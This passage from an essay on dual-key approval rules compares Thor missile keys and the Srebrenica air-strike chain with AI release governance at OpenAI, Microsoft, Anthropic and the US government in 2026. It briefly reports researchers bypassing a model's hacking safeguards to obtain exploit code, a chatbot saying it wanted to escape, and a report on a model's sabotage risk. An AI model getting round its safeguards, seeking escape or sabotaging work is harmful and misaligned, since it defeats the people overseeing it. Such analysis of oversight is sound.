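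The British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in each launch, and the missiles had no electronic locks, so Twigge and Scott think a British crew might have been able to arm a missile without the American. They find it almost inconceivable that the American could have overridden the British. In 1960 an RAF officer armed a missile by accidentally leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that looking for ways round the dual-key control was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them.

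The original plan was to store the warheads separately from the missiles, so preparing a missile would take between 24 and 57 hours. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, so in May 1960 it was decided to keep the warheads on the missiles. The US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, had been advised that the firing key would then be the only real American control.

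### Getting ready needed only one key

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. On the morning of 27 October the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told the head of the RAF that he wanted no visible preparations. Later that day Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of RAF Bomber Command, raised its alert level. He had 59 of the 60 Thors ready to launch within 15 minutes, compared with about 39 normally on standby.

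Cross had the authority to order this alert without asking ministers, and Twigge and Scott find no evidence that he exceeded it. He apparently did not consult the Americans either, although the US Air Force in Britain must have known about it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom they quote, found no sign in the records that leaders in Washington knew about the British alert.

Washington was meanwhile treating the readiness of the missiles in Cuba as a sign of Soviet intentions. If Moscow had judged the Thors the same way, Cross's alert could have made war more likely, even though neither government had turned a key. Like Varro's march before Cannae, a preparatory step one party takes alone may change the situation before the joint decision. An AI developer could similarly sign up customers for a model before asking a reviewer to approve its release.

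The RAF withdrew the last Thors in August 1963, and no government had tried to fire one in war. The keys may have made an unauthorised launch harder, but their record does not show that they prevented one.

### Two people, and too many guards

American nuclear forces also use a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, each able to recognise a mistake or forbidden act by the other. This protects against one rogue or careless person. But unlike the two officers at a Thor site, who answered to different governments, the two people usually answer to the same commander and may both obey a bad order.

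After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure, because any guard might help a thief. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 0.5% with five guards and 4.9% with 50. The two-person rule reduces this danger because a traitor cannot act alone.

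Sagan also describes "social shirking", in which each guard relies on the others to stay alert, as the nurses did when double-checking medicines. Managers may also take more risks because they feel better protected, which he calls overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simplified security system, in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including faults that spread through the whole system. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

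The Thor accident was a fault of this kind, because one man's clumsiness defeated a control meant to require two people. Fitting the warheads permanently also somewhat resembled overcompensation, because it removed the protection of separate storage and made safety depend more on the keys. But the main motive was speed, and there is no evidence that officials did it because the keys made them feel safe.

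### Why bombing in Bosnia needed two consents

War began in Bosnia in April 1992. The following year the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas", mainly to protect Bosnian Muslims from Bosnian Serb forces. Kofi Annan, who ran UN peacekeeping for much of the war and later became Secretary-General, examined what followed in a UN report, *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999). The UN commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on the safe areas. The Council authorised 7,600 and relied on the threat of NATO air power to make up the difference.

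Some NATO members wanted to bomb when and where they chose. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali objected because the UN was responsible for the peacekeepers on the ground, and its officials feared Serb retaliation against them. Under an agreement of 9 August 1993, he had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, the UN Force Commander and the NATO commander for southern Europe both had to consent to each air strike.

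The agreement gave a key to each organisation whose people were at risk. In April 1994 NATO aircraft attacked Serb forces advancing on Goražde, another safe area. The Serbs seized about 150 UN personnel and shot down a NATO plane. The NATO commander then refused to approve more attacks on small battlefield targets. In May 1995 NATO bombed ammunition bunkers, and the Serbs took hostage or trapped more than 400 UN personnel. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's senior civilian in the region, told his general in Bosnia that the safety of UN personnel now came before carrying out the mission.

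Nobody held a key on behalf of the people in the safe areas. The Serbs had no key either, but they could discourage the UN from approving air strikes by taking hostages.

### The path of a request

A Dutch battalion of about 600 soldiers in Srebrenica could request close air support, meaning attacks on forces that were attacking peacekeepers. (The UN used "air strikes" for wider bombing.) The request went to a regional headquarters in Tuzla, then to the UN command for Bosnia in Sarajevo, and then to Zagreb, where the Force Commander, General Bernard Janvier, made a recommendation to Akashi. If Akashi approved, NATO still had to agree.

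The UN's single key therefore required four approvals, and NATO's added a fifth. If each person or office independently approved 90% of justified requests, only 59% (0.9⁵) would get all five approvals. When the peacekeepers first asked for air support, at Bihać in March 1994, the approvals took so long that no aircraft attacked.

### Srebrenica, 6 to 11 July 1995

Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. The United Nations report reconstructs these requests, although some went by telephone and left no written record:

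| Date | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | The Dutch commander asks for help after a tank fires on an observation post | Tuzla approves, but Sarajevo discourages the request |
| 8 July | He asks again after further attacks on the post | Sarajevo prefers to withdraw the soldiers |
| 9 July | Sarajevo sends Zagreb a written request with targets | Zagreb keeps it as a standing request and warns the Serbs |
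| 10 July, evening | The Dutch ask again as Serb infantry approach the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approve, but Janvier waits until morning |
| 11 July, morning | The Dutch ask again, probably twice | Akashi approves at 12:17, and aircraft drop two bombs at about 14:40 |

On 6 July the chief of staff in Sarajevo thought the attack did not meet Janvier's criteria, which allowed air power only as a last resort. Three days later an aide correctly told Akashi that no request for close air support had reached Zagreb. Sarajevo had stopped the earlier ones. Staff officers had in effect used the UN's veto without the keyholders' knowledge. A UN official who briefed the Security Council on 10 July did not mention the refusals, apparently because nobody at headquarters in New York knew about them.

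Janvier's decision that evening is easier to defend. It was dark, the situation was confused and the bombs might have hit friendly troops. According to a UN cable published by the National Security Archive, Janvier also thought other means could deal better with the fighting, which was between infantry. The Dutch commander also saw no use for aircraft that night, but wanted them ready at six the next morning.

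At seven the Dutch were in their bunkers, expecting large air strikes they believed NATO had already arranged, while their superiors were waiting for them to report a new attack. The BBC's *Timeline* says the Dutch commander then learned that he had used the wrong form. The UN report lists the wrong form as one possible reason for a half-hour delay, along with an incomplete form and broken fax lines. UN headquarters in Zagreb eventually signed the form it had held since 9 July, so the new paperwork was unnecessary. Meanwhile, NATO's planes, which had been in the air since six, had gone back to Italy to refuel.

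The Serbs raised their flag in the town at 14:07, about half an hour before the bombs fell. They then threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to stop the air attacks, and he did. Over the following days Serb forces murdered more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys, according to Arab News' *UN General Assembly declares Srebrenica genocide remembrance day* (2024). International courts have ruled that the killings were genocide.

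Annan concluded that close air support was clearly justified once Serb tanks fired on the observation posts, five days before the town fell. By that standard, the refusals on 6 and 8 July were false rejections. But approval might not have saved Srebrenica, since the Serbs could have taken more hostages.

But the Serbs' plans were still modest when the early requests came. Serb documents and officials indicate that they first meant to take only part of the area, and decided to capture the town after concluding that the UN would not stop them. Prosecutors at the trial of the Serb commander Ratko Mladić argued that the capture was a "rolling decision", according to the National Security Archive (2015). Even a small air strike on 6 July might have discouraged Mladić more than a large one on 11 July.

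A Dutch documentary offers another explanation for the refusals. It used declassified American documents to argue that the United States, France and Britain decided in May 1995 to stop air strikes and did not tell the Dutch (DutchNews.nl, 2015). If so, the long chain of approvals was not the main reason for the refusals. But the decision cannot have ruled out all air support, because NATO attacked on 11 July.

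### Moving the UN's key

On the morning Srebrenica fell, Boutros-Ghali offered Akashi the authority to order air strikes, and Akashi declined. Ten days later, ministers from 15 countries met in London under a British chairman. The chairman read out a warning that any attack on Goražde would meet a forceful response, although Russia objected to parts of the outcome and some participants later said they had reached no consensus. NATO then decided that bombing could begin when its commander and the UN's jointly judged it necessary. Akashi worried that this would make air strikes almost automatic, but Boutros-Ghali gave the UN's key to Janvier. NATO soon extended the arrangement to Sarajevo and two other safe areas.

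On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so his key had passed to General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Smith had long argued for firmer action. In May, Akashi had rejected his request for air strikes.

Smith first waited for a group of UN soldiers to leave Serb territory, and hid his plans from Mladić so that the Serbs would not detain the soldiers. He turned his key at about eight that evening, roughly nine hours after the attack, without consulting his superiors or the governments that had supplied the troops. His NATO counterpart agreed, and the bombing began early on 30 August.

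The rule still required both organisations to consent, but the UN had shortened its side of the chain, and fewer peacekeepers were within the Serbs' reach. The UN's key had also passed to a man more willing to use it, much as command had passed to the bolder consul before the attack at Cannae. This was partly luck. Janvier had urged caution at a meeting with American negotiators less than two weeks before, and might have taken longer to act.

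The two commanders also agreed that the bombing would continue until both thought the threat to Sarajevo had ended. Akashi wrote to the Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, that UN officials could not stop it. In July the Serbs had ended the air attacks by threatening hostages and frightening one government. The same tactic was now much less likely to work, because NATO also had to agree to stop.

This is a reason against the rule, drawn from the earlier model of dangerous training runs, that either keyholder can always stop an action alone. Under that rule, a criminal who wanted to halt an AI company's defence against a cyberattack would need to threaten only one keyholder. A wrongful halt is less dangerous for most training runs, since stopping them rarely exposes anyone to an attacker.

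Annan judged that the use of force in August and September 1995 helped end the war. Croatian and Bosnian government forces were also gaining ground at the time, so the bombing was not the only cause.

### When doing nothing does harm

If one keyholder did not respond, a Thor stayed on the ground. This could have weakened the threat of retaliation against a Soviet attack, but Britain and the United States had other nuclear weapons. During the Cuban crisis, Macmillan even offered to temporarily disable all 60 Thors, under UN supervision, if that would help the Soviet leader save face. At Srebrenica, by contrast, the Serb advance continued while UN officers waited for one another.

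Withholding an AI model usually resembles the Thor case. People lose whatever benefits the model would have brought, and some of those losses may be serious, but the developer can still release it later. Requiring two approvals therefore makes sense when the possible harm from release is great.

Withholding a security fix is more like the refusals at Srebrenica. If criminals are already using a flaw in a model to steal customers' data, they can continue while the keyholders wait for a meeting. Delaying an emergency shutdown is similar when a model is already damaging other computer systems. In both cases, either keyholder should be able to act alone and inform the other immediately, unless stopping the model would put people in greater danger.

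A developer could abuse this exception by describing a more capable model as a security fix. The rule could prevent this by letting one keyholder act alone only to block a feature, repair a specific flaw or return to an earlier version. Any change that gave the model new abilities would still need both approvals.

Some releases should also be treated as emergencies. Suppose criminals already have a model that finds weaknesses in hospital software, and a company has a similar model that could help hospitals find and repair those weaknesses first. Withholding it would leave the hospitals exposed. The keyholders could agree in advance to give such defenders limited access within a day unless a keyholder openly objected. Junior staff could advise against a request but not stop it from reaching the keyholders.

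## Two approvals inside and between AI companies

AI companies have tried several kinds of second approval. In October 2015, two months before they and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about a Safety Board for the lab they were planning. According to TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026), Altman called the board the "second key" for releases. He proposed that he and Musk be its first two members and perhaps add three more over the following year. The founders would have been checking decisions they had helped to make, so the board would have fallen far short of the separate investigation that prediction 1 calls for.

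Later arrangements gave the second approval to a business partner, a panel of experts, a fellow executive or a committee of directors. The value of each depends on who can start a decision, who can refuse it, what the second approver sees and who can abolish the rule.

### The joint safety board

OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built those models into its own products. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit.

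The companies had jointly chosen the levels of capability that triggered a review. The review had to come before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Teams from the companies documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and the review also tried to establish what the model could do. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had released publicly that March. Microsoft separately reviewed each product later, when it could add and test further protections.

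The board had no stated role in starting or continuing a training run. Microsoft was well placed to stop one, since OpenAI used its computers, but nothing in its description suggests it would do so on the board's behalf. The description also leaves out who decided that a model had crossed a threshold. If the developer decided, it could avoid a review by judging its model to be below the threshold.

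Microsoft called the process a "review" and did not say whether either company could block a release. OpenAI's directors later wanted to know which features the board had approved, so they evidently thought it could also withhold approval. If they were right, the companies had a dual-key rule.

### GPT-4 in India

In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI in *The New Yorker*, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their findings about the safety board. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. The board had not approved the test, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

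Microsoft's account changed over the years. In 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". This statement described only how the testing began, so it was compatible with a GPT-4 test in 2022.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a *New York Times* report of June 2024, also published by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. He also said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. Microsoft denied his account of the test. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized his claims because his only specific complaint concerned something that "some employees believed". Microsoft later confirmed the test, as Madhyamam Online reports.

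The confirmation establishes which model Microsoft used, but it is less clear who at OpenAI knew. According to the same summary, OpenAI advised against the test, yet Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if Microsoft asked first and then went ahead without telling anyone.

The episode fits prediction 6, that a determined party will ignore a missing approval unless someone can stop it. Microsoft could run GPT-4 in its own search engine, so nothing physically prevented the test. OpenAI could not easily punish Microsoft, which supplied its computers and invested another $10 billion in it in 2023. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

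Microsoft could argue that a small trial is a precaution. Its 2023 paper listed gradual release among the protections for Bing's chatbot, because engineers can fix problems that appear among a few users before many more people are exposed. The Indian tests may well have produced useful warnings. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot, also known as Sydney, months before a *New York Times* columnist published a conversation in which it said it loved him and wanted to escape.

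This argument would have been a good reason for the board to approve a trial, but it does not justify running one without asking. A keyholder who does not know about a trial cannot ask for its results. The companies could have avoided the dispute by agreeing that any use by people outside the two companies counted as a release.

### What OpenAI's directors could see

OpenAI's nonprofit board of directors supervised Altman, the chief executive, but relied on him for news of the safety board. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of the Indian test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Another, Helen Toner, looked into GPT-4 features that Altman had described as approved and found that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner's inquiry is a small example of prediction 1, because she found the problem only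 by looking beyond what Altman had told her.

More evidence emerged in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Musk accused Altman and others of betraying the organisation's charitable purpose. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in Futurism that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

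Musk's lawyer seems to have had the same episode in mind when he alleged that Altman released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. Musk's side had paid David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations, to testify. According to Piedmont Exedra, he told the jury that if the allegation was true, no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

Altman defended his character in court, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). The judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But an interview with OpenAI's lawyers in The American Lawyer (2026) makes clear that OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether Murati's account was right, and that account still rests only on her sworn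 recollection of one conversation.

If she is right, the six predictions left out a simple way to avoid a second approval. The party that wants to act can tell the other keyholder that the decision does not need one. In Rome, a consul could hardly have told his colleague that the lawyers had suspended the colleague's veto, because the colleague could have forbidden the action anyway. To prevent such a claim, the safety board would have needed the sole right to grant exemptions, in writing.

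The directors' one strong power was to dismiss Altman. They did so in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. McCauley later testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman returned within days, after employees protested and Microsoft intervened.

Microsoft therefore helped restore the head of the company it shared the safety board with. It had a great deal of money at stake in OpenAI's success, so it was unlikely to criticize OpenAI's releases severely. Prediction 4 is that keyholders who gain from the same decision will tend to trade approvals, and Microsoft, the second keyholder, was also OpenAI's largest backer.

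### A clause about general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft had a separate rule that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 OpenAI said it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the rule's wording through seven years of announcements.

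At first OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, but the contract later limited what it could declare to be AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is easier to check than whether a machine outperforms people at most work, but it measures something different. A company could earn $100 billion by selling advertisements beside an ordinary chatbot, or build a system that surpassed most human workers and earn little because rivals had done the same. Even the profit test left room for dispute, because it concerned what the systems could earn, not what they had earned.

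OpenAI and Microsoft both had too much at stake to judge impartially whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it until AGI was declared. Declaring AGI a year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI (OpenAI, 2025). This was a dual-key rule, but only OpenAI could start the process. If OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it, perhaps to keep Microsoft's goodwill, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

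The agreement that added the independent panel also made its verdict matter less. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. A verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods.

Microsoft's access to the research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel had not reached a verdict, so Microsoft could not extend it indefinitely by disputing the evidence. The revenue share, however, would continue until the panel verified AGI. That default suited Microsoft much better than OpenAI. Under prediction 2, this should have given Microsoft the stronger position in any negotiation.

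Microsoft could now pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the computing power used to train its models would be limited. OpenAI described the limits as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would have constrained only later and much bigger training runs. The announcement did not explain who would measure the computing power.

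On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. They replaced the agreement on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

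The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are very probably right, because the revenue share and exclusive rights no longer depend on AGI. The announcement also does not mention the research methods or the computing limits, so those may have survived in some form.

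OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and its total payments to Microsoft were limited. Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a revenue share, and a declaration of AGI could not end its income from OpenAI early. The panel had been part of the contract for six months, but OpenAI had not declared AGI, so the panel had nothing to verify.

Other people also had an interest in the clause, because it once contained a promise that the most powerful systems would fall outside a commercial licence, leaving OpenAI's nonprofit board free to decide how to use them. The companies traded that promise away, as prediction 4 would suggest, although most of it had already gone in October 2025. One benefit of the change is that OpenAI and Microsoft can now discuss how capable a model is without billions of dollars depending on the answer.

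### Anthropic's two officers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models acquire dangerous abilities. Under the October 2024 version, two people made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold for stronger safeguards and whether its safeguards were good enough. They were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for making sure the company followed the policy. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the supporting report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

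Two officers who share one decision are rather like two consuls. If both had to agree, the company had a dual-key rule. The directors and the Trust received notice, but the decision did not need their approval.

Unlike the consuls, the two officers were not equals, because one of them ran the company. Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, was a co-founder and so harder to overrule than an ordinary employee. But he also shared in the company's success, and a second keyholder with the same interests as the first is less likely to refuse approval.

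Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions, four of which took effect between February and May 2026. Its summary of the changes does not say who makes the final determination under the latest of these, version 3.3, or whether either officer can block the other. It is more specific about the Trust, which gained three powers in version 3.2:

- The Trust can ask for an outside review of the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the dangers of its deployed models.
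- It must approve the reviewers whom Anthropic selects.
- It receives regular briefings from the company.

These powers affect what the Trust knows, but none of them lets it refuse a training run or a release. The right to approve reviewers is a small dual-key rule, in which Anthropic proposes a reviewer and the Trust can say no. This stops Anthropic from choosing a friendly reviewer by itself, but if the two cannot agree, there might be no review at all. The Trust would be stronger if it could appoint a reviewer after a fixed period of disagreement.

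An outside reviewer could find what a company missed in its own account. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.1 clarified that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just doubling the productivity of researchers. If a Risk Report understated that speed-up, a trustee who relied only on the report would think the company was further from the threshold than it was.

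METR's finding supports prediction 1, although it does not show that a more accurate report would have changed anyone's decision. It also came about three months later. A review that late can correct the next report, but a keyholder needs the correction before deciding on a release.

Anthropic has admitted that this judgement is difficult. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, so that outsiders could examine some of the reasoning.

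The company can also change the rule it judges itself by. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and lengthened the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed its main security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time.

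Anthropic published both changes and gave a sensible reason for the longer interval, which was meant to avoid rushed and poorer tests. But a company that struggles to meet a requirement can usually find a sensible reason to relax it. A second party could help by deciding whether a change fixes a problem with the policy or just lets the company avoid a requirement, but the Trust's listed powers do not include approving changes to the policy.

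Two less prominent measures may be more dependable. One is Anthropic's policy, updated in March 2026, for employees who want to report a breach or ask about one informally. McCauley heard about the Indian test by luck, but a reporting channel that employees trust gives a second party some chance of hearing about such things regularly.

The other measure appears in Anthropic's non-binding security plans of October 2024. An engineer who wanted access to a model's weights would need a colleague's approval and a physical authentication device, and the access would be temporary. A computer can enforce this rule by refusing to open the files, so the rule resembles the Thor keys more closely than any of the approvals for releasing a model do. It would protect against a thief or a careless engineer, but it would not restrain the chief executive, because both employees work for the same company.

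### A committee of directors at OpenAI

OpenAI gave its strongest internal veto to a committee of directors. In September 2024 it announced that its Safety and Security Committee, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would become independent of management and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Executives start the process and the committee can stop it, so the committee has more power over releases than Anthropic's listed changes give the Trust. But this appears to be a veto rule, and it would do little if executives briefed the committee as poorly as Altman is said to have briefed the directors in 2022. According to the Sun Journal, a separate Safety Advisory Group of staff receives a scorecard of risks and only advises the company's leaders.

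The Sun Journal also describes a useful precaution before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Because time for testing was short, the company's leaders agreed in April on a fallback, according to an OpenAI representative. If the tests revealed anything alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the safety team had already tested. The testers could then report a serious problem without being blamed for cancelling the launch. In the bargaining model, a reviewer gets better terms when refusal leads to a tolerable result, which the company had arranged in advance. The weakness was the launch date, which left the testers little time to find a problem.

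### Who can abolish the second key?

| Arrangement | Who starts | Who can refuse | What the second party sees | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety board | The company planning a release | The board, though Microsoft went ahead without it | Files from both companies' staff, if they submit any | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| AGI clause before October 2025 | OpenAI | No outside body | Not public | OpenAI and Microsoft |
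| AGI clause with the panel | OpenAI | The panel | Not public | OpenAI and Microsoft, without the panel |
| Anthropic's two officers (2024) | Anthropic's staff | Either officer, if both had to agree | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic's Trust (2026) | Anthropic | The Trust, but only over reviewers | Briefings, and any outside review it requests | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's executives | The committee | What executives and staff provide | OpenAI, within promises to two states |

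In nearly every case, the people whom the rule restrains can also change it. The consuls, by contrast, could agree not to use their own vetoes, as the second board of ten did, but they could not take the veto away from the next year's consuls. OpenAI and Microsoft could permanently end the AGI clause by mutual agreement, and the panel had no right to object.

OpenAI's committee is a partial exception. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the committee and its power to halt a release. If OpenAI abolished the committee now, it would have to answer to officials who do not share in its profits, although it is uncertain how firmly they would enforce the promise.

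Companies that share a key could give a similar role to an outsider, such as a court-appointed trustee, whose consent they would need to weaken the rule. It would be easier to require public notice of changes. If the AGI clause had required twelve months' public notice of any change, it would have stayed in force until April 2027, and the panel could have ruled on any declaration that OpenAI made before then. A notice period would also delay fixes to a bad rule, so it should apply only to changes that remove a keyholder or reduce what a keyholder can see or refuse.

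## The developer and the state: United States model releases in 2026

A company can change approval rules it wrote itself, but it cannot remove its government's power to intervene. In June 2026 the United States government forced one company to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to delay a release, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any power to license AI models. In both cases the developer acted first, and the government could stop it.

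### An order that only asks

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order grew out of Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days.

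The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government early access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model before the public. The 30-day period for government access comes before release to those partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that.

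Every step is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. As written, it gives the government neither a veto nor a key, because a developer may release a model whether officials approve, object or do not answer. It also requires nothing before a training run or internal deployment. Still, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order creates a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

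### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable was for the public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's claim that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

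At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

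The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models, had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Using it, they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers also raised concerns. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such models. The worry was reasonable in principle, since by Anthropic's own account Mythos was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and only the safeguards distinguished Fable from it.

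Anthropic replied that this bypass had revealed nothing dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could repeat the test.

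On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also added a filter that it says stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocks harmless programming requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

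The Commerce Department's order was a veto after the act. Unlike Bibulus, who could not make Caesar stop, the department made Anthropic comply within hours. The order worked because Anthropic had kept control of the model's weights. If the company had published them on 9 June, an order three days later would have been too late.

Stopping a model already in use also harms people who rely on it. Some of the partners who lost Mythos were using it to protect software, and the first to regain access had waited two weeks. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was obstructing defensive work. Prior consent would have avoided the sudden loss, but it would also have made those defenders wait.

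### GPT-5.6 waits for an answer

OpenAI had shown the White House what its next model, GPT-5.6, could do before releasing it. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of customers. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

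TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration also believed a gradual release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

The limited preview began on 26 June, the day Altman had planned for an open launch. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which customers took part. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was participating. TechSpot and Axios say the government approved the customers, and TechSpot says it did so case by case.

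OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The government evidently caused the delay, but OpenAI also saw some value in a phased release, saying that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company could go ahead with the release, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials.

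A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. This accurately describes the June order. But OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's best models off the market, and it waited for the government's answer before its own public launch. Without an answer, GPT-5.6 would probably have stayed in preview for longer, so in practice OpenAI was working under a dual-key rule.

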